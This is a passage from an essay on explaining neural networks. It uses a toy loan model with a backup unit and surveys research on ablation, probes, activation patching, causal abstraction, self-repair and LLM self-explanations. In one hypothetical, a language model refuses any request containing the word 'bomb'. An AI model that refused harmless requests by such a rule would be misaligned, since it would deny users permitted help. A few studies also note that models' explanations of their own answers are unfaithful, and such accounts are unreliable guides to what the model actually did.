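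Méloux and colleagues work through a simpler case, in which two units copy the same input and either one is enough to produce the output. Simplicity is no basis for choosing between the two single-unit circuits, because they are mirror images. Questions about setting one unit at a time again single out the circuit that contains both units. Méloux and colleagues also prove that adding questions can rule out perfect explanations but never create new ones. The difficulty in practice is knowing which questions to add, and in the loan model we already knew where the backup was.

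The choice of D also matters. If the researcher had recorded the sum h1 + h2 instead of the decision, ablating h2 alone would have shown an effect, because the sum falls from 2 to 1 for 48 applicants. Their decisions stay the same only because a sum of 1 is still enough for approval.

### Removing the postcode's influence

Suppose the bank now has to stop using postcodes. From the causal answer, its engineer learns what is wrong but not which part of the model to change. Deleting h1, the unit that copies the postcode, mostly fails to fix the problem, though it seems the obvious repair and looks safe because it changes only two decisions. The model then depends on h2, which approves people only if they have both a high income and a favoured postcode. A different postcode would still change the decision for all 51 of the 100 applicants who have high incomes.

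A better repair is to make h1 take income instead of postcode, so that h1 = max(0, x1), and to leave h2 unchanged. The model then approves exactly the applicants with high incomes. This changes five decisions. The three high-income applicants from unfavoured postcodes are now approved, and the two low-income applicants from favoured postcodes are now refused. h2 still responds to postcode, but only when income is high, and then h1 is already enough for approval.

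| Change to the network | Decisions that change | Decisions that depend on income afterwards | Decisions that depend on postcode afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Set h2 to zero | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Set h1 to zero | 2 | 50 | 51 |
| Set both to zero | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Make h1 take income as its input | 5 | 100 | 0 |

The number of decisions a repair changes is a poor guide to how much of the problem it fixes. Deleting h1 changes fewer decisions than giving it a new input, but leaves most of the problem in place. The clerk's rule, "approve if income is high", now gives the right answer to every question in both sets, although it hasn't changed.

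An engineer would also need to know that the repair depends on the threshold. After the repair, high-income applicants have a sum of 2 if their postcode is favoured and 1 if it is not. If the bank later became more cautious and required a sum of 2, postcode would again decide the outcome for all 51 of them. Postcode would have a milder effect if the bank began using the sum to set interest rates. The engineer could see this from the formula for h2, but not from testing the repaired model's decisions at the present threshold.

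### What a refused applicant would learn

If the bank gives the clerk's rule to one of the 47 applicants with a low income and an unfavoured postcode, she learns that people with low incomes are refused, which is true of her and of nearly everyone like her. She might reasonably take this as advice to earn more and apply again. If she did so from the same address, the model would still refuse her.

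The causal answer is that a favoured postcode would have got her the loan at her present income, but a higher income alone would not. She needs this answer if she wants to know why the model refused rather than approved her. However, it concerns the entries on her form, which may not be independent in life. A higher income might have let her move to a favoured postcode and so helped her get the loan, even though the model's decision does not depend on income. Whether that is likely depends on rents, which nobody can learn by examining the network.

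She would learn from a mechanistic answer that neither hidden unit was active and that h1 alone would have been enough for approval, but this adds nothing she can act on. The backup, h2, has no bearing on her refusal because it could never be active for someone with her income. The backup would matter to a lawyer checking the bank's claim that deleting h1 had solved the problem.

The engineering answer would probably disappoint her. The repaired model still refuses her, but now because of her income, so the advice that was wrong before the repair is now correct. Even if she had won a court case to stop the bank from using postcodes, she would still have no loan. Of the 50 people the original model refused, only the three with high incomes would gain anything.

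### From two hidden units to a large network

Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) argue in *Understanding (With) Toy Models* that some extremely simple and idealised models show only how something is possible. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, simulated residents move house if fewer than about 30% of their neighbours share their colour, and the town becomes segregated even though the residents would prefer a mixed one. The model shows that segregation can arise without strongly racist attitudes, but not that it arose that way in Chicago.

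The loan model similarly refutes the general claims that an account which predicts well must have found the causes, and that a part must be idle if removing it changes nothing. One counterexample is enough, and the loan model is a real network, though a tiny one, so the arithmetic holds exactly. But its numbers are made up, including the 95% overlap between income and postcode. They are no evidence of how often an account that predicts well misleads people about causes in practice, or of how common backups are. The example also leaves out repayment, which a regulator would need to know about to judge the model.

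Much of what made the example easy also disappears in a large network. We knew what both inputs and both units stood for, and we could try every combination. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tried every combination in real language models, but only for 12 selected neurons at a time, which already have 4,096 subsets. A layer of 10,000 neurons has almost 50 million pairs, before counting larger subsets. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, could not list all the circuits in a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, but they found 3,209 that worked in its last few layers. They accept that their small networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who thinks larger networks don't have the problem of rival explanations has to show why.

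Yavuz also found that the neurons he chose rarely interacted as strongly as h1 and h2 do. He used two-step questions, such as naming the villain opposed to the main character of *The Lion King*, and measured how much each intervention reduced the model's preference for the right answer over the intermediate one. In three models, only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had a joint effect that differed clearly from the sum of their separate effects. This does not rule out backups, because he measured a score rather than a decision. In the loan model, the effects of h1 and h2 on the sum also add up.

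Even setting a neuron to zero can mean something different in a large network. In the loan model, zero is a normal value for h1, because h1 is zero for everyone in an unfavoured postcode. Zeroing h1 therefore gives it the value it would have if the applicant lived in an unfavoured postcode, although h2 still receives her real postcode. Yavuz zeroed 12 neurons in a language model while it answered questions about capital cities, and its preference for the right answer fell by 27%. When he instead gave the same neurons the values they had for other capital cities, almost nothing changed, because their activations were nearly constant across questions. The model needed these neurons to answer well, but he found no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

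## Predictive explanation: foreseeing what the network will do

A clerk whose rule matches 95 of a bank's 100 decisions can tell most applicants what to expect, even if the rule cites the wrong input. To judge such a rule as a predictive explanation, we need a comparison: someone who has the explanation should predict the network's outputs on new inputs better than someone who does not. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) puts this test into symbols. Let x be an input, y the network's answer to it, e an explanation of that answer, and x′ a different input. A predictor P, which can be a person or another model, guesses the network's answer to x′ twice:

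guess without the explanation = P(x, y, x′)

guess with the explanation = P(x, y, e, x′)

An explanation is useful if guesses about the network's output are right more often with it than without it. Researchers call this property simulatability, or counterfactual simulatability when the guess is about an altered version of the original input. The comparison with unaided guesses matters because many outputs are easy to predict without an explanation.

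An explanation can pass this test and still describe a bad system. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". That would be a foolish policy, but anyone who knew it could predict which harmless requests the model would refuse and which harmful ones it would accept.

### Simple models that stand in for the network

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), builds a small surrogate for one output at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a review, and records the network's output for each. It then fits a simple model to those outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs. Formally, it looks for the surrogate g that minimises

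L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here L measures how much g differs from the network f on the altered copies, πₓ gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity.

Such a surrogate is accurate only near the input it came from, and sometimes not even there. Imagine a network that scores how favourable a review is from 0 to 1. It gives 0.8 to "not bad", 0.1 to "bad", 0.4 to "not" and 0.5 to an empty review. If all four count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum gives "not" a weight of +0.3 and "bad" a weight of 0, because "bad" raises the score by 0.4 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is absent. A reader might conclude that "not good" will score higher than "good".

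In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations of this kind help people predict a model's outputs. Students made predictions before and after seeing explanations from one of five methods, including LIME. The models classified film reviews and census records. Hase and Bansal chose test cases on which the model was wrong as often as it was right, so nobody could do well just by working out the correct answer. They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped with the census records, and a method that showed similar past cases helped people predict the effect of changes to an input. The students' ratings of the explanations did not indicate which ones would help them.

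### Language models' accounts of themselves

A language model can also explain its own answer. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2023) checked expectations like this against the real answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that the explanations often led readers to wrong predictions. Explanations that people found more plausible did not lead to more accurate predictions. The study did not include a comparison with readers who saw no explanation.

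Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct guesses in 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One volunteer changed a correct guess to a wrong one after reading an explanation that compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs. The volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

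Language models gain more from these explanations than people do. When Hong and Roth used models as predictors, a weaker one improved by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one by about 15. The stronger one had less to gain because it already predicted well without help. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, allow for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

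normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In one study, 18 models judged people described in real datasets, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained each judgement. They also judged moral dilemmas about car accidents. Five other models then predicted the judgement on a case that differed in at most two respects. Explanations from all 18 models improved these predictions, with normalised gains from 11% to 36.5%. On the same scale, Hong and Roth's volunteers gained about 5%. The tasks differed, but Hong and Roth also found that a model's guesses matched people's only about 60% of the time, so gains for models are weak evidence of gains for people.

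An average gain can also hide serious failures. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, though anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

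Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. The model Gemma-3-27B, for instance, misread a line of code that picks a random number. It gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts when the code called its two inputs "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when it called them "a" and "b". Karvonen and colleagues then gave another model the conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour.

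Some of these predictors could also use one of three tools for reading the first model's internal activity. One tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite that activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. A feature is a pattern taken to represent something, such as a topic. The other two tools described the activity in ordinary language or answered questions about it. None of the tools improved the predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but almost never connected the two. One tool's descriptions contained an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that worked. The predictors were not allowed to intervene on the network, because doing so would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The result is therefore evidence against these tools as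 aids to prediction, but not against interventions on a network's internals.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a model has any advantage over other models in explaining or predicting its own behaviour. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, and the normalised gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict the effects of edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other, and found that neither had an advantage in predicting itself. Both results could be right, since the explanations of a model without such training may contain useful hints that another model can learn from examples. Useful hints need not describe the steps a model took. Claude's account of how it does addition is mistaken, but it would still lead a reader to predict the right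 sums.

### Predicting mistakes from the training task

We can also predict what a network will do from what it was trained to do. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the fact that language models are trained mostly to predict the next word in internet text. They inferred that these models would do worse when the right answer is improbable text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

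One of these tasks is decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. We can describe the model's job as finding the most probable output given the input. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well the coded message fits a proposed answer, and the second measures how common that answer is as text. If a model applied the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong answer and the second would not matter, but models apply it imperfectly. Suppose the correct decoding of a sentence ends in "a bridge of their owl", and the model's estimate of the first factor is nine times higher for "owl" than for "own". If "own" is a thousand times more common in that position, the product of the two factors still favours "own" by about 111 to 1. McCoy and colleagues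 don't claim that the model carries out this calculation, only that its behaviour should look as if it did.

GPT-4 did turn this "owl" into "own". To test the prediction more widely, McCoy and colleagues took sentences from news articles, replaced some words with less likely ones, and then shuffled the words to make the sentences less likely still. They also compared common tasks with rare ones of similar difficulty, expecting the model to do worse on the rare ones because it would have seen fewer examples of them. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

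| Task | Likely answer or common task | Unlikely answer or rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a 13-place shift cipher | 51% (news sentence) | 13% (shuffled sentence) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (likely sentence) | 53% (unlikely sentence) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical order) | 32% (reverse alphabetical order) |
| Apply a formula to a number | 33% (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 0% (similar formula with no special use) |

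Sorting numbers is a useful check because ascending and descending order are about equally common in text. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending. Its mistakes also fitted the account. When it failed on a rare cipher, it sometimes produced a famous quotation, such as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), reports the predicted effects across five models and eleven tasks. These results do not prove that next-word prediction is the only cause, since a person decoding a message by hand would also be tempted by likely words.

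The pattern persisted even when a model was trained very differently. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), the same team tested a preview of OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering. On the cipher, o1 scored 92% on the most likely sentences and 47% on the least likely, so its worst result was close to GPT-4's best. The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared, but it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. On one rare cipher, o1 was about as accurate as on the common one but used far more text to work out its answers.

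Models have improved greatly since then, and a model that makes no mistakes on these tasks cannot show a difference in accuracy between easier and harder cases. The prediction concerns only which cases are harder, so it doesn't help predict how well a new model will do overall. Some uneven preferences remain, at least in small models. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. No shift was a better answer than any other, but each model consistently favoured some over others.

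In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rated questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, such as how much reasoning or specialist knowledge a question demands. They used the ratings to predict which questions each of 15 language models would get right. These predictions were better than those made directly from the text of the questions, especially on new kinds of task. The ratings also give a reason why a model is expected to fail, for example because a question demands more specialist knowledge than the model has shown. Like McCoy's team, Zhou's team did not need to look inside a model to make its predictions.

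### Treating the network as an agent

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a reason to count such accounts as explanations. He distinguishes three "stances" we can take to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we ignore most of the physics and rely on what its parts are for, as when someone uses a diagram of a chainsaw. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We can predict a chess computer's moves, for example, by assuming that it knows the rules and the position and wants to win, and then looking for good moves. Calculating the flow of electrons could give a more exact prediction, but would take an enormous amount of work. McCoy and colleagues' account of language models is closest to the design stance, since it relies on what training shaped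 them to do.

In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett imagines Martians who can predict human behaviour from physics alone. They foresee every movement of a man who phones his wife to say he is bringing his boss home to dinner. But they cannot see why an ordinary listener, who knows nothing about the particles, can also predict that a car with two people in it will soon arrive at the house. The Martians have missed a real pattern that would have held even if the man had taken a different road. For Dennett, describing people in terms of beliefs and desires picks out such patterns.

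Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, applies this idea to systems that make decisions about people. We judge a council's ban on tall buildings by its stated reasons, not by scans of the councillors' brains. He argues that a similar explanation is often enough for judging an automated decision, provided it allows predictions clearly better than chance. For example, he imagines a tool that rates prisoners as high-risk if their offence has a seriousness above 8 and they are over 21. Given these "beliefs" and the tool's purpose, we can predict that an 18-year-old first offender whose offence has a seriousness of 7 will be rated low-risk. We can also ask whether the rule is fair.

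Zerilli does not think predictive power is sufficient by itself, because someone could predict every output by running a copy of the system and still not understand any of them. So he also requires a short explanation in terms of reasons. But the clerk's rule about income is short, gives a reason, and predicts well, even though the reason is false. Zerilli says the cited factors must really have influenced the output, but he uses prediction to check this, and the clerk's rule would pass most such checks.

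One of his own examples has a similar weakness. Dressel and Farid (2018) showed that age and number of previous convictions predict reoffending about as accurately as a real risk tool that uses 137 variables, but he cites them as showing that those two facts suffice to predict the tool's output. Both methods were right about 65% of the time, and two methods with that accuracy could disagree on up to 70% of the people they assess.

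### Whether successful prediction is enough

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave the classic defence of a close link between explanation and prediction in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). They argued that both involve deriving an event from general laws and particular conditions. For example, an astronomer can derive an eclipse from the laws of motion and the earlier positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. The same derivation is a prediction if the eclipse is still to come and an explanation if it has already happened.

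Two well-known counterexamples suggest that this structure is not enough. A sharp fall in a barometer's reading lets us predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because low air pressure causes both. And if the Sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. We can derive either length from the other, but normally only the pole's height explains the shadow's length. Van Fraassen's story of the tower shows that an unusual context can change which fact explains the other, but not that every derivation explains.

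In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), Hempel divided the thesis in two. He still held that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but left open whether every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. He discussed the small white spots that appear inside the cheeks before a measles rash. They predict the later symptoms but don't seem to explain them. The claim he kept is also doubtful. Untreated syphilis explains the paresis of van Fraassen's mayor, but nobody could have predicted it, since most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis. Similarly, a phrase in a prompt might explain a language model's strange reply even if the model gives that reply only once in fifty attempts.

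The statistician Galit Shmueli shows in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) that the two aims can require different models even when the true causes are known. She uses a standard result about the expected squared error of a prediction:

expected error = irreducible noise + bias² + estimation variance

Bias is the systematic error that comes from using the wrong form of model, and estimation variance is the error that comes from fitting the model to limited data. Suppose an applicant's years at her current address really add 0.1 to a risk score, but with few past cases our estimate of this effect has a standard error of 0.3. Leaving the factor out adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected squared error, while including it adds 0.3² = 0.09, so the model that omits a real cause predicts better. A clerk with a few dozen past decisions may predict best with a rule that an engineer would rightly call incomplete.

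### Unfamiliar inputs

A barometer's reading also falls when someone carries it up a mountain, whether or not a storm is coming. Predictive explanations of networks raise the same practical worry, because they may rely on a connection that holds in familiar cases and fails elsewhere. Méloux and colleagues point out that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can give arbitrarily different predictions for new data. If the bank opened a branch in a town where many high earners lived in postcodes it did not favour, the clerk's rule could fail for most of them.

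One reply is to test predictions on unfamiliar inputs as well, and some accounts do well on such tests. The ratings that Zhou and colleagues used kept much of their predictive value on new tasks, and McCoy and colleagues' prediction held for a model trained in a different way. Karvonen and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour in ordinary conversations also became better at predicting it in conversations that another system had designed to provoke misbehaviour.

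This reply makes prediction a much better test of understanding, but the person now has to predict how changing an input, such as an applicant's income or postcode, would affect the output. Karvonen and colleagues already ask questions of this kind about edited prompts. An account that lets someone answer such questions correctly across a wide range of cases is a causal explanation, at least of how the inputs affect the output. Prediction is enough for causal explanation here only because the predictions include the effects of interventions.

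Many people do not need that much. A bank manager who wants to know how many loans the model will approve next month can use the clerk's rule, as long as next month's applicants resemble last month's. The rule would have predicted 51 approvals in the hundred cases, and the model made 50.

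## Causal explanation: what makes a difference to the behaviour

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward gives an account of causal explanation in which X helps to explain Y if some intervention on X would change Y. Air pressure therefore helps to explain a storm, but a barometer's needle does not, because pushing the needle down by hand would not bring on a storm.

An intervention on X, in Woodward's sense, must not affect Y except through X. To find out whether its loan model uses income, a bank has to change the income on a form and keep the postcode the same. Comparing rich applicants with poor ones is not enough, because the two groups also tend to live in different postcodes, and the model might be using those instead.

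Many things pass this test. Cutting the power would change every output of a network, but nobody would accept a working power supply as the reason for refusing a loan. Woodward therefore also asks how many "what if things had been different?" questions an explanation lets us answer. From "the postcode decides", we can predict what the loan model would do with a different form. From the formula h1 + h2 ≥ 1, we can also predict that if the bank raised the threshold to 2, only the 48 applicants with both a high income and a favoured postcode would get a loan.

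In most sciences, performing the intervention is the hard part. In an artificial network, researchers can record any activation and set it to any value, limited only by computing power, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Researchers still have to decide where to intervene and what the result means.

### Three places to intervene

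Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio", with the masculine article, although the English sentence does not give the doctor's sex. Why did the model write "el"?

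One answer is about the input. If the sentence had been about a nurse, the model might have written "la". Another is about internal activity. Suppose a certain neuron is active whenever the model chooses a masculine article, and changing its activation changes the article. A third is about the training data, since a model trained on as many examples of female doctors as of male ones might have learned a different pattern. All three can be true at once. A user can act on the first by rewriting the sentence, an engineer needs the second, and whoever collects the data needs the third.

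Answering the question at one place may not answer it at the others. In the imagined training data, "doctor" and "male" always occur together, so the neuron could stand for either. Lee and colleagues observe that the model is basing gender on profession only if the neuron stands for "doctor". Sentences about male nurses and female doctors could show which one it stands for.

Changing one word of an input often changes several properties at once, and some properties, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, can't be removed from a sentence. Changing the training data requires retraining the network, which is expensive for a large model. Most research on causes inside networks therefore involves intervening on internal activity.

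### Information that a network holds but does not use

Before such interventions became common, researchers often relied on probes, small classifiers that read a property such as tense off a network's activity. They took a probe's success as evidence that the network used the property. But success shows only that the activity predicts the property, and the network may not use it.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether information that a probe can read from a network is information the network needs for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some networks, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Comparison networks had the same number of examples in mixed tenses. They then used a probe to read the tense of new sentences from each network, where guessing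 would score 50%. In one pair of networks, the probe scored 82.8% on the network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% on the comparison network.

The networks started with numerical codes for words that other researchers had trained on other text. Much of the information the probes detected was already in these codes, and the networks retained it. When Ravichander and colleagues used random codes instead, the probes' accuracy on tense fell to 60–63%.

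Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, intervened on the internal activity of BERT, a 2018 language model trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a probe to read a property off BERT's last layer, removed the directions of activity that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no simple probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. They then checked how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

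| Property | Probe's accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction before removal | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation between words | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

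The probe could usually detect where a phrase started, but BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Removing information about parts of speech clearly made its predictions worse. In these runs, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, so BERT may make slight use of it. Earlier layers may also have used the information before it reached the last layer.

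They conclude that grammatical relations matter too, but their control experiment barely supports this. Removing the information about grammatical relations meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions reduced accuracy almost as much. When the word was hidden, accuracy was 4.7% after either removal.

These networks are now very old and small, but later work has strengthened the case against inferring from a probe's success that a network uses the information the probe finds. Méloux and colleagues gave film reviews to a BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing, and a probe could still tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones with some success. Probes can still be useful to an operator who wants to detect harmful text, because that task requires a reliable signal, whether or not the network uses it.

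### Activation patching

Deleting information shows whether a network needs it. Activation patching replaces one piece of activity with another, and so can show what difference the activity makes. Suppose we want to know which part of a language model makes it continue "The key next to the counter" with "is" rather than "are":

1. Run the model on "The keys next to the counter" and store the activation of one component.
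2. Run it on "The key next to the counter" and record how strongly it prefers "is".
3. Run it on "The key next to the counter" again, but replace the component's activation with the stored one. Let everything after it compute as usual.
4. Compare the two preferences.

If the patched model leans towards "are", the component carries something that makes a difference to the verb. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the effect as

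effect = π(x | do(A = a(x′))) − π(x)

Here x is the sentence the model is completing and x′ is the other sentence. A is the component, a(x′) is its activation on x′, and π is the model's score for a particular word. The "do" marks an intervention.

The model really produces the stored activation, but it does not always produce an activation of zero, as Yavuz's neurons for capital cities showed. Patching also includes a contrast class. Patching from "keys" is used to explain why the verb is singular rather than plural, and patching from "door" would explain something else. A component may matter for one contrast but not for another.

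### Testing a proposed algorithm

Patching can show that a component matters without showing what it contributes. To find that out, researchers can propose an algorithm and check whether swapping activity in the network has the same effect as swapping a value in the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm computes whether each pair matches and then checks whether the two results are the same.

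Let numbers stand for the objects. In the input 3, 3, 5, 2, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. In 4, 1, 6, 6, the first pair doesn't match. If we replace the verdict on 3 and 3 with the verdict on 4 and 1, both verdicts in the first input become "no match", and the algorithm's answer changes to yes.

If a network carries out this algorithm, the same swap should work inside it. Geiger and colleagues describe a small hand-built network in which two neurons compare the first pair:

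h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

Both neurons are 0 if the numbers are equal, and one of them is positive otherwise. For 4 and 1, they are 3 and 0. Copying both values into the run on 3, 3, 5, 2 should make the network answer yes. Copying h2 alone would change nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. The two neurons together represent whether the numbers are equal, and patching only h2 would miss this.

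Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. If the match is perfect, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that it leaves out detail but gets the effects of interventions right. In symbols,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network and H the algorithm. The intervention i on the network corresponds to the intervention ω(i) on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables. Intervening on the network and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

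Trained networks are seldom as tidy as the hand-built one. Geiger and other colleagues could not find separate sets of neurons for the two verdicts in a network trained on the matching task. They did find the verdicts after a rotation, which replaces individual neurons with weighted mixtures of them. A procedure called distributed alignment search learns the rotation by adjusting it until interchange interventions give the results that the algorithm predicts.

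### Backup pathways

McGrath and colleagues found that a language model can partly make up for the loss of an important component. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays professionally. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer, a part that moves information between words, with its output on other prompts. They then measured how much each later layer contributed to the original answer.

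In the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest, later layers compensated for about 70% of the loss. Some of this compensation came from another attention layer that contributed more. The rest came from layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer and now lowered it less. The team named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

A component's direct effect is what it adds to the answer's score while everything else stays fixed, and its total effect also includes the reactions of later parts of the network. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head, one of the units in an attention layer, that adds 0.5 to the score directly. If removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, later parts have compensated for the other 0.3.

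When single heads were removed from several models reading ordinary text, the models often compensated for the loss, but usually only in part. The amount of compensation for the same head varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the compensation needed no backup component, because it came from a step that rescales all the activity before the output. Removing a head often makes the total activity smaller, and the rescaling then amplifies whatever remains.

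Layers also counteract each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The reversal grows with the size of the addition. Some of what looks like repair after an ablation may therefore be this ordinary correction shrinking because there is less to reverse.

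An engineer who wants to know whether a model would still work without a layer needs the total effect. Someone who wants to know what produced the answer in the intact model needs the direct effect, which measures what the layer contributed even if another layer would have compensated for its removal. Similarly, h2 in the loan model could produce 48 approvals by itself, although ablating only h2 changed no decisions.

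### Matching any algorithm to any network

Backups can make a real cause look irrelevant. Causal abstraction has the opposite problem: with enough freedom in the translation, almost any algorithm appears to be at work. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved this for translations that can be as complicated as we like, provided they are reversible. The proof rests on five assumptions:

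- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activity, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps, in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

Given these assumptions, some translation makes the algorithm match the network under every interchange intervention. Roughly, this is because each layer still contains all the information in the input, and changing its activity can produce any output. A complicated enough translation can therefore compute what the algorithm would do and set the activity accordingly. The translation then performs the computation that we wanted to find in the network.

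Sutter and colleagues also found such translations in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second and picks the other person. With a flexible translation, the algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights and, less closely, trained models that were too small to do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network gives right answers.

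But they could not match everything. For the task of comparing pairs, they tried one algorithm that only copies the first object and does the rest in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50%, probably because their translation was not flexible enough. The learned translation also failed when the test sentences about giving used names that had not appeared in training.

Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, nearly any physical object runs nearly any program. They accept the result and still count the network as implementing the algorithm, because anyone who had the translation could use it to control the network exactly as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that not every such implementation is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a network will do beyond the cases they have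 studied. If a child has really learned to compare pairs of shapes and faces, we expect her to be able to compare arrows too, but a translation fitted to shapes and faces may not help us predict what the network will do with arrows.

This reply is convincing because it leads to a test that a fitted translation can fail, as happened with the new names. But the test has to use a different kind of input, because the translations that matched random networks also worked on new sentences of the same kind.

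Another reply is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues studied, these matched the algorithm well only after the model was trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. The researchers find this suggestive but say they cannot justify preferring simple translations in general. If a network stores something in a complicated way, a rotation will miss it.

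### Misleading directions

Simple translations can also mislead. In 2023, Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described an illusion that arises when researchers patch a single direction of activity. Suppose part of a model's activity consists of two numbers, u and v. The number u is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later part of the model depends on it. In ordinary use v is always 0, though a positive v would push the model towards "are". Neither number explains the model's choice of verb, which some other part controls.

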